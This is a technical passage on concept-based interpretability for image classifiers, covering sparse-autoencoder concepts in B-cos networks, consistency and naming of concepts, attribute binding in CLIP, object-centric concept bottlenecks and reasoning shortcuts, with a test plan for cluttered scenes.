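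*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder's dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and usually 8 to 32 of them can be active at each position. The later layers receive only the features rebuilt from these concepts, so everything that reaches the class scores passes through the concepts.

The two sums follow in four steps:

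1. The B-cos layers before the SAE turn the image $I$ into features, $F = M I$, where $M$ is their unrolled matrix for this image.
2. The encoder computes the activations $U = D E F$. $E$ holds its weights, and $D$ holds a 1 for each activation it keeps and a 0 for each one it drops.
3. The decoder rebuilds the features, $\breve F = V U$, and the network discards $F$.
4. The remaining B-cos layers, with the unrolled matrix $N$, compute the class scores, $L = N\breve F = N V U$.

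The last line gives the score of class $c$ as a sum over concepts $k$ and grid positions $p$:

$$L_c = \sum_k \Big(\sum_p [NV]_{c,(k,p)}\,U_{k,p}\Big).$$

The expression in parentheses is concept $k$'s contribution to the class. The first two lines give the activations in terms of the image, $U = D E M I$, so a concept's total activation is also a sum over pixels. Both sums are exact only because the SAE has no added constants, which would contribute to a concept without belonging to any pixel.

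In an invented example, the class score for a blackbird is 6.0, with 3.0 from a red-shoulder concept, 1.8 from a black-head concept and 1.2 from a reed concept. The red-shoulder concept's activation is 5.0, with 4.1 from pixels on the wing, 0.7 from the rest of the bird and 0.2 from the background. In a real example from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, a concept for the color yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same algebra connects concepts in different layers, and a concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a wheel concept.

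Because all classes share one dictionary, the sums can also help explain mistakes. For example, the model classified one photograph of a basketball game as volleyball. Concepts that respond to balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both class scores, which a map of the important pixels alone wouldn't have shown.

### Accuracy, deletion and user ratings

Inserting the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in every network and layer that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues selected, including a vision transformer. On CUB, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The SAE also adds little computation. A DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with the SAE and 104 seconds without it.

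The researchers tested the concept contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important and recording how fast the class score and the overall accuracy fell. Both fell faster when concepts were ranked by their contributions than when they were ranked by saliency or Sobol indices, two established importance measures, especially in earlier layers. The Sobol comparison may be somewhat unfair, because that method repeatedly perturbs random sets of concepts. With so many concepts, the researchers could run only 4 rounds of sampling instead of the 32 used in earlier work, which makes the Sobol estimates noisier.

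In the earlier layers, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent average features that the SAE needs to reconstruct any photograph. When these concepts were protected from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared, and the contributions still gave the better ranking. But the largest entries in an explanation from such a layer may have nothing to do with the particular bird being classified.

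A user study with 38 volunteers compared 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts with 60 single channels of the original B-cos network. Participants saw the ten images that activated each concept most and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. They gave the FaCT concepts much higher ratings. Adding the pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The real benefit may be smaller, because the published comparison focuses on concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and concepts picked for a low rating tend to score higher when rated again. Participants also didn't have to use the concepts to predict anything, and two people who both rated a concept 5 may have seen different things in the pictures.

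### Should a concept match a part that people annotated?

Earlier tests of consistency, such as the one by Huang, Xue and colleagues, check whether a prototype falls on the same annotated body part in different images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that a network may use visual patterns that nobody annotated. On PartImageNet, their model had consistent concepts for the mast of a ship, for grass and for the white stripe on a dog's face. A test based on annotated parts would count all three as failures, because the dataset has no annotation for the mast or the grass, and its annotation of the dog's head is much larger than the stripe.

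Their alternative, the C²-score, uses the image network DINOv2 to judge whether a concept marks similar content in different images:

1. Compute the concept's pixel map for an image and scale it to add up to 1.
2. Average DINOv2's features over the image, using the map as weights. The result, $e_k(I)$, describes what concept $k$ marks in image $I$.
3. Compare these descriptions for every pair of images. With $s_{k,I}$ as the concept's share of activation in image $I$, the consistency is
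$$\sum_{I\neq J} s_{k,I}\,s_{k,J}\,\cos\big(e_k(I), e_k(J)\big).$$
4. Average over all concepts and subtract the consistency of random maps.

Subtracting the consistency of random maps matters when a method finds separate concepts for each class, because any two patches from photographs of blackbirds look somewhat alike. Random maps had a consistency of about 0.40 within a single ImageNet class and almost 0 across all classes. A blackbird-only concept with a consistency of 0.60 would therefore score 0.20, while a concept shared by many classes with a consistency of 0.45 would score 0.45.

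For the last block of a ResNet-50, the C²-score was 0.37 with FaCT's concepts and 0.09 with the network's own channels. The score's ranking of the late-layer concepts correlated positively with each of the 38 participants' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them.

I would not read this as settling the dispute in favor of DINOv2.

A concept called "red wing" that always marks reeds would also get a high C²-score, because reeds resemble each other, but a test with annotated wings would reveal the error. If a model's builder says that a concept means "red wing", it makes sense to check it against the position of the wing. For a concept that nobody has named yet, the C²-score can show whether there is anything consistent to name. The score covers only the 5% of images that activate a concept most, so it can miss that a concept responding strongly to red shoulders also responds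 more weakly to red berries.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) return to human annotations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, and add two synthetic datasets, synCUB and synCOCO. These contain pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, so a tester can check whether the matching concept responds to that attribute. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from untrained ones, so anyone who reports a consistency score should also compute it for an untrained SAE.

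### What exact sums don't guarantee

The small B-cos unit above shows a limit of exact traces. With the input vector (3, 4), the second input contributes 0 to the output of 1.8. But changing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input vector then points in exactly the same direction as the weights. The second input had lowered the output by changing the effective weights, and its contribution of 0 doesn't reflect this.

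In a photograph, reeds could likewise change how much the wing pixels count toward "red wing" while the map shows only the wing. So the removal test is still needed even when the map is exact. FaCT's deletion experiment doesn't replace it, because that experiment removes concepts rather than parts of the image. BagNets are less prone to this problem because nothing outside a patch can change that patch's score.

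The sums are exact even when the concepts are meaningless, because the four-step derivation doesn't require a trained SAE. If $E$ and $V$ contained random numbers, every class score would still be an exact sum of concept contributions, and every concept an exact sum of pixel contributions. The classifier would probably be much worse, but the explanation would be just as faithful to it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness doesn't make a concept interpretable, and some of their concepts got low ratings from users.

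### Do other training runs find the same concepts?

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. To measure the difference, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained each kind of SAE three times on the features of a CLIP transformer. They matched each direction in one run with a direction in another, then computed the average cosine similarity of the matched directions and the average correlation between their activations. Each dictionary had 12,288 directions, with about 128 active at a time.

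| Method | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| TopK SAE, the kind in FaCT | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

Some TopK directions matched well across runs, while others were paired with directions that responded to unrelated images. In FaCT, the SAE is part of the classifier, so each run produces a different classifier with its own exact explanations. If someone has checked that concept 17 responds to red shoulders, that may no longer be true after the SAE is retrained.

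Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of FaCT. But the SAEs they compared differed in the number of active concepts, so the scores don't measure how much the dictionary changes when only the random starting point changes.

ConSDL, which Choi and colleagues propose, drops the encoder. An ordinary SAE guesses the activations in a single step, and poor guesses then distort the dictionary during training. ConSDL instead searches for the best activations $a$ for each input $x$, given the current dictionary $W$:

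$$\min_{a\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x - Wa - b\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second keeps most activations at zero but makes the rest too small, so the method refits the nonzero activations without that term. Another penalty grows when two directions that are active together become nearly identical.

In tests on synthetic data with a known dictionary, ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.98 to the true directions when using 3,072 directions, but only 0.18 when using 12,288. Methods that agreed better across runs also tended to recover the true directions better, though agreement doesn't prove that the directions are correct, because two runs can share the same mistake.

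ConSDL's advantage is smaller on real networks. Averaged over 36 settings with image and language models, it beat the strongest existing method by 1.9% on directions and 13.3% on activations. It also needs 30 search steps per input, so it trains and runs more slowly than an ordinary SAE. Choi and colleagues didn't test it inside a classifier such as FaCT. For the pixel contributions to still add up exactly there, the constant $b$ would have to be removed and the refitting would have to run to completion.

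Even with better agreement, there is no single correct list of concepts. On CLIP, a small ConSDL dictionary had one direction for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. A builder still has to choose how fine-grained the concepts should be.

### Naming what the model found

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues named some of FaCT's concepts with CLIP-Dissect, which picks the word from a list whose CLIP scores over many images best match the concept's activations. In the basketball example, the names "balls" and "jerseys" fit, but the concept for limbs was named "flexible" and one for people in sports shirts was named "rugby". Each name was the best of three suggestions, so a fully automatic choice might have been worse.

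Other methods also name a unit after finding it. Network Dissection compares a unit's activation map with annotated regions, and MILAN writes descriptions of the image areas that activate the unit most. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that such methods don't test whether the named unit affects the prediction.

Their own method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts with the names and leaves the classifier unchanged:

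1. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. Filters remove vague terms and near-duplicates.
2. To locate a concept, the program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid, one at a time, and records how well CLIP matches each marked image with the concept's name.
3. These similarities form a fixed matrix $S$, with a row for each image location and a column for each name. The method then looks for a matrix $W$ of nonnegative feature directions such that $S W^\top$ approximates the classifier's features.
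4. For a new image, it keeps $W$ and estimates how much of each direction the features contain. The result is one map per name.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three methods that find unnamed concepts. The insertion score measures how well the most important concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much the prediction worsens when those concepts are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

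| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| LAD with learned values in place of $S$ | 0.942 | 0.507 | – |

The last row suggests that the CLIP maps help to find directions that matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show that the names are right. Both scores depend only on the directions, so swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" afterward wouldn't change them. CLIP may also be unreliable for small parts, since its score for a bird's part hardly depended on whether the part was visible. In addition, LAD no longer uses CLIP in step 4, so nothing keeps the map for "pointy ears" on the ears. A useful control would be to repeat the experiment with concept names from an unrelated class and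 see how far the deletion score falls.

Starting with names also limits what LAD can discover. A language model asked about a tench will probably list fins and scales, but may omit the fingers that BagNets relied on. Such gaps may partly explain FACE's better deletion score on ImageNet, because FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, whether or not a name fits it.

A concept's name is a guess until someone tests it on new images, whichever method supplied the name. A test of "red wing" should use images of birds with and without red wings, along with red berries and other red objects, and should examine moderate activations as well as the highest ones. If the concept separates the birds with red wings from those without, repainting the wings in the same photographs will show whether the score depends on their color.

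## Handling scenes with many objects

In a photograph of a single bird, nobody has to ask whose wing a "red wing" score describes. A street scene is harder. A list of concept scores can correctly report that "red" and "car" are both present without revealing whether the car is red. If the car and a bus swap colors, the list stays the same:

| Scene | Red | Blue | Car | Bus | Is there a red car? |
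|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue car, red bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

A class predictor that receives only this list must assign both scenes the same class, however powerful it is. If a real model distinguishes them, the information must have leaked through small differences in the scores.

Attribute binding means linking each attribute to the right object. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) set two requirements for a model that binds. It must score every color and shape in the scene above every absent one, and it must score every object in the scene above every absent combination of color and shape. The list in the table meets the first requirement but not the second.

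### Does CLIP know which object is red?

Many CBMs take their concept scores from CLIP, so they inherit its errors. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could match computer-drawn images of two objects to the correct caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy was 56% on CLEVR, a dataset of simple colored shapes, and 50% and 51% on two datasets of rendered animals, compared with 50% for random guessing.

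CLIP's image vector nevertheless contains information about which color belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to read the color of a particular object, such as the cube, from that vector. On CLEVR the probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colors, even though the test images contained only color–object pairs missing from the training set. Probes reached only 66% on vectors from a control encoder, which the researchers trained to recognize all the attributes without linking them to objects.

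This information is weaker in scenes with many objects. Probe accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many. A classifier did better at detecting one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images to captions stayed at chance.

Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. They could subtract the vector of one object, add that of another, and a probe would usually read the edited scene correctly. Each object's vector is in turn roughly a sum of vectors for its concepts. If that second sum were exact, the two street scenes would have the same vector:

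$$(u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{car}}) + (u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{bus}}) = (u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{car}}) + (u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{bus}}) .$$

The binding information must therefore lie in what this sum leaves out. In CLIP, the remainder follows no simple rule that carries over to new combinations, which probably prevents the image and text encoders from representing it the same way. Transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch on synthetic scenes did learn such a rule once the training data covered enough combinations, so the weakness isn't inherent in representing a scene with one vector.

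A concept score based on the similarity between an image and the text "red car" is unreliable when the scene also contains other red things and other cars. A concept layer trained on CLIP's image vectors, with "red car" as a single label, can use information that the text comparison misses. Koishigarina and colleagues also improved the text comparison by training one matrix that transforms the text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. The gains on photographs were smaller, from 63% to 69% on one test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on one with swapped captions.

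Heat maps of individual images show related problems. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), the prompt "a green square" makes CLIP highlight both a red square and a green circle. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows photographs dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, where CLIP's map for "person" highlights seemingly random places. Objects that are not the main subject may therefore get poor scores even when the model doesn't need to match attributes to objects.

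### Scoring each object separately

An obvious remedy is to cut the scene into objects and give each one its own list of concepts. According to Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, earlier bottleneck models of this kind worked only on synthetic images. Their own framework, Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks (OCB), handles photographs:

1. A pretrained model proposes boxes that might contain objects, each with a certainty score. Steinmann and colleagues tried Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, and Segment Anything (SAM), a general segmentation model.
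2. A filter removes boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain. With Mask R-CNN, a box must cover between 1% and 85% of the image and have a certainty of at least 0.2.
3. The filter goes through the remaining boxes from most to least certain and drops any whose intersection over union with an already accepted box exceeds 0.5. It keeps at most $k$ boxes.
4. SpLiCE, a method that describes a CLIP image vector with a small number of words from a large vocabulary, computes concept scores for the whole image and for each crop. If there are fewer than $k$ boxes, zeros fill the empty places.
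5. The model combines these lists into one.
6. A linear layer predicts the class. This is the only part that needs training.

Suppose a photograph shows two pelicans, and "pelican" scores 0.4 on the whole image and 0.6 and 0.5 on the two crops. Steinmann and colleagues compare five ways to combine the scores:

| Method | Result for "pelican" | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.6 | The strongest score |
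| Sum | 1.5 | Total strength |
| Count | 3 | Number of nonzero scores |
| Sum and count | 1.5 and 3 | Both totals |
| Concatenation | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | Every score and its crop |

The count for two pelicans is 3 because it includes the full image. It would also be 3 if the detector drew two boxes around a single pelican, an error Steinmann and colleagues show for an airplane.

### Where the object gets lost

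The first four methods combine each concept's values across crops separately, so they bring back the problem with the street scene. The maximum, sum and count for "red" are the same whether it comes from the car's crop or the bus's crop. A user could look up the individual crops, but the class predictor has access only to the combined values.

Concatenation lets a reader see that "red" and "car" belong together, but a linear layer still can't use that connection reliably. Suppose every score is 0 or 1 and the detector may list the two vehicles in either order. The layer has eight weights, one for each of the four concepts in each of the two positions. The sum of the class totals for the two orderings of "red car, blue bus" includes each weight exactly once, and so does the sum for "blue car, red bus". The two sums are therefore equal, so no choice of weights can put both orderings of the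 first scene above a threshold and both orderings of the second below it.

A simple fix is to combine the attributes within each crop first. For "red car", the model could take the smaller of the scores for "red" and "car" in each crop, then the maximum over crops:

| Scene | Car crop: red, car | Bus crop: red, car | Smaller score in each crop | "Red car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue bus | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.8 |
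| Blue car, red bus | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |

A user can still follow this calculation, but its results are only as reliable as the boxes. A crop of the blue car that includes part of the red bus could get high scores for both concepts.

### COCOLogic

To test reasoning about several objects, Steinmann and colleagues built COCOLogic from COCO photographs. It has ten classes, each defined by a logical rule over COCO's object labels, and includes only images that satisfy exactly one rule. Some examples:

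| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car, but not both | 4,188 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

None of COCOLogic's ten rules involves an attribute such as color, and a perfect list of the object categories in an image would determine its class. COCOLogic therefore tests whether a model finds the relevant objects and combines them correctly, but not whether it binds attributes to objects. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a linear layer is poorly suited to rules such as "one or the other but not both".

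The table below gives their main results. VOC and COCO are multi-label tasks, where a model has to name all the categories in an image, and are scored by mean average precision. SUN397, a dataset of scene types such as mountains, is scored by accuracy. COCOLogic is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on its ten classes.

| Model | VOC | COCO, broad categories | COCO, specific categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
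|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level CBM | 82.4% | 84.7% | 59.2% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Image-level CBM, equal capacity | 82.9% | 86.3% | 61.7% | 74.9% | 60.0% |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4% | 86.9% | 63.3% | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8% | 87.3% | 64.1% | 75.3% | 68.8% |
| Neural network on CLIP vectors, no concepts | 89.6% | 89.7% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 66.0% |

The equal-capacity model has about as many active concepts per image as OCB, which makes it the fairer comparison, since extra concepts alone improve the scores. OCB still scores higher on every dataset, but with Mask R-CNN it leads by only 1.0 to 2.9 points on the multi-label tasks.

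The 8.8-point lead on COCOLogic is the most impressive result but the hardest to generalize, because Mask R-CNN learned to find objects from the same kind of annotations that define the COCOLogic classes. The 62.4% with SAM is probably a better guide for builders without a detector trained on the relevant objects. The 68.8% is also the best of 30 combinations of aggregation method and box limit, the worst of which scored 59.8%.

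Small classes add uncertainty to the balanced accuracy. Each class contributes a tenth of the score, so classifying one image of "Animal Meets Traffic" differently changes the result by at least 0.4 points. The published variation of about 0.1 points between training runs doesn't include this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images.

Steinmann and colleagues also compared OCB with a Coarse-to-Fine CBM, which scores image patches instead of objects. With dense concept scores in both models, OCB got 68.6% on COCOLogic and the patch-based model got 65.8%, though the patch-based model's score varied by 1.6 points between runs. The same comparison lists 89.6% for OCB on SUN397, a figure I doubt because it is ten points above the classifier without concepts.

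### More boxes and smaller crops

Extra boxes help on some tasks and hurt on others. On COCO's specific categories, increasing the number of boxes from one to ten raised the result from 60.9% to 64.1% with maximum aggregation. On COCOLogic, the result with sum aggregation peaked at three boxes and fell to 65.4% at ten, probably because faulty or duplicate boxes can make an image appear to break a rule that excludes a category or requires an exact number of objects.

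With the sum, a single box reached 67.8% on COCOLogic, about a point below the best result, so most of the gain can't come from representing several objects separately. A close-up of the most certain object may give CLIP a clearer view of something the image-level scores didn't capture. With the maximum, accuracy rose from 64.3% with one box to 68.7% with three, so additional objects contributed more.

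Including small objects often improves classification. Lowering the minimum box size from 5% of the image to 0.5% raised classification performance from 62.3% to 64.3% on COCO's specific categories and from 67.7% to 69.3% on COCOLogic. Performance on SUN397 fell slightly, since small objects matter little for recognizing scenes such as mountains. Crops of small objects also tend to produce noisy concepts, so these gains don't show that the concepts are correct.

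It is still unclear whether the concepts are grounded, because Steinmann and colleagues measured task performance but only showed examples of the explanations. In one example, crops of a dinner table show a fork and a wine glass that the image-level list had missed. Once a box is fixed, the crop's score depends only on what is inside it, which Grad-CAM can't guarantee. But the box may contain neighboring objects, and the "pelican" concept may still respond to the water around the bird.

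The whole-image scores have no such limit, and removing them lowered the result on VOC from 85.8% to 77.5%, below the image-level CBM. Concatenation is the better choice for builders who want to know which object supported a prediction, because it keeps the image-level contribution separate from those of the crops. Its best result was 2.5 points below the best overall on COCOLogic and 0.1 to 1.8 points below on the multi-label tasks.

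### Attributes tied to parts

A box around an object doesn't show which part an attribute belongs to. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* deals with this problem and a related one, that a concept such as "head: streamlined front profile" can fit both a fish and a person. In a photograph of an angler holding a fish, the angler's head could count as evidence for the fish.

The paper's object-aware model, OA-CBM, defines every concept as a part plus an attribute:

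1. A language model lists the visible parts of each kind of object, then the visual features of each part. A program removes near-duplicates.
2. The network compares each description with every position in the image. It smooths the resulting maps across neighboring positions and takes account of relations between concepts.
3. A separate module produces a mask of the target object.
4. The network multiplies each concept map by the mask and pools the result into a concept score.
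5. A linear layer predicts the class.

If "streamlined head" has a value of 0.8 on the fish and 0.7 on the angler, and the mask is 1.0 on the fish and 0.1 on the angler, the masked values are 0.80 and 0.07. The mask doesn't depend on the class label, so the concept can keep its general wording.

The OA-CBM paper measures localization, which Steinmann and colleagues do not. It adds attributes to two datasets with outlined parts, one from ImageNet photographs and one from CUB, and tests the model with different amounts of help. The figures are the harmonic mean of the intersection over union for classes seen in training and for unseen classes. They are for the version of OA-CBM that uses CLIP for images and Llama 3 for text.

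| What the model receives | *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, ImageNet objects | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask and class label | 51.4% | 33.9% |
| Object mask only | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 20.8% |

Replacing the true mask with the model's own lowers the score by only 1.3 points on the ImageNet objects and 3.9 on the birds. Withholding the class label lowers it by 14.4 and 9.2 points, respectively. Finding the object is therefore less of a problem than deciding which attributes apply to it.

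The language model wrote the attributes for whole classes or groups of similar species, so the ground truth has the same weakness as CUB's species-level labels. The tests also measure overlap with a part, not evidence dependence.

OA-CBM can classify in several ways, and only some keep the concept scores tied to image positions. With scores taken from image patches and ten concepts per class, it identified 63.3% of the birds on CUB, whereas a standard CLIP version identified 67.8% but localized concepts less than half as well. Its accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode produced them. A single foreground mask also can't show which of two adjacent birds has a red wing. That requires a separate mask for each bird, or crops like those in OCB.

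### Correct answers from swapped concepts

Labeling every object in a crowded scene is expensive, so it is tempting to supply a logical rule and let the model work out the concepts from the final answers. This can fail even with perfect data. Suppose the rule is "cat or dog", and the model has learned to call every cat a dog and every dog a cat:

| True animals | Model's concepts | True answer | Model's answer |
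|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | No | No |
| Cat | Dog | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Both | Yes | Yes |

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut, in which the model follows the rule and predicts the right labels but uses the wrong concepts. In their main example, a car confuses pedestrians with red lights but still drives correctly because it has to stop for both. If someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would mistake pedestrians in the road for red lights and drive on.

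Marconato and colleagues calculate the number of possible shortcuts by counting the mappings from true to predicted combinations of concepts that keep every label correct, then subtracting 1 for the intended mapping. If the label is "cat or dog", an image with neither animal has to map to "neither". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three that give "yes", so there are $3^3 - 1 = 26$ shortcuts. Swapping cats and dogs is one, and predicting "cat" for every animal is another.

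More images with the same yes-or-no label don't help, because the swapped model is right about all of them. Concept labels do:

| Combinations with concept labels | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Cat only | 8 |
| Cat only, dog only | 2 |
| Cat only, dog only, both | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the model learns the labeled combinations perfectly and treats all images of a combination alike. It also places no limits on the concept detector. If the model instead classifies each animal's crop separately as either "cat" or "dog", only three shortcuts exist, and labeling some cat crops and some dog crops removes all of them. There are also no shortcuts to begin with if the final label is more informative, with a different class for each of the four combinations.

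For some rules, additional examples are enough to rule out misread concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that reads two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Given the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it could get both sums right while reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

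The problem gets worse when the model also has to learn the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. If the training set never has an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but the wrong one for an even digit followed by an odd one. In the paper's experiments, established remedies for reasoning shortcuts often failed when the model also had to learn the rule.

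COCOLogic has the same ambiguity, since a model that confuses couches with chairs can still recognize an empty seat. OCB doesn't learn its concepts from the class labels, so training can't swap them. But high accuracy on COCOLogic doesn't show that the concepts are correct. Even with correct concept labels, a cat detector could rely on the sofa underneath the cat.

### A test plan for clutter

A builder can start with artificial scenes, where the right answer is known, and then move on to real ones.

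In the grid pointing game, the tester combines several photographs, only one of which contains the concept, into a single image. The score is calculated as in the energy-based pointing game, with the target cell as the marked region. A uniform map scores 25% on a two-by-two grid and 11% on a three-by-three grid. Moving the target between cells helps keep any preference the model has for one position from skewing the results.

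To test binding, the other cells should share one property with the target. These invented results are for the concept "red car":

| Cell | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 40% | 85% |
| Blue car | 28% | 6% |
| Red bus | 27% | 5% |
| Blue bus | 5% | 4% |

Model A scores above the 25% that a uniform map would get, but more than half of its evidence comes from red things that aren't cars or cars that aren't red. If the other cells had held unrelated photographs, model A might have looked as good as model B. A grid is still easier than a real scene, because its objects have sharp borders between them and don't overlap.

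Distractors that share the target's color or shape can test whether a model binds the two. For example, the search for a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes can be adapted to photographs or rendered scenes. Half of the images should contain the target, and the number of other objects should vary from a few to several dozen. Accuracy at each object count shows where binding fails. Pairs of scenes with swapped colors are also useful, because a model that detects "red" and "car" but not which object is red should prefer the correct scene in about half of the pairs.

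**Remove one object at a time.** The tester hides each object in turn, with the same kinds of controls as for parts of a bird, and records the score for "red car". Here is an invented example with a starting score of 0.90:

| Hidden object | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Red bus | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Blue car | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Tree | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The red car is the model's main evidence for "red", but the bus also provides some. Hiding both at once would show how far one can substitute for the other.

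With OCB, the tester should run this test twice, once with the original boxes and once with new ones, because hiding an object can change which boxes the detector proposes. The whole-image scores still depend on the object's pixels if only its crop is deleted from the list, so the object itself must be hidden.

When a rule treats two concepts alike, such as cats and dogs, a person should check their names by labeling a few dozen scenes that contain only one of the two, and some that contain both. If the "cat" concept scores high on dogs, the model has confused the two, even if all its final answers are correct.
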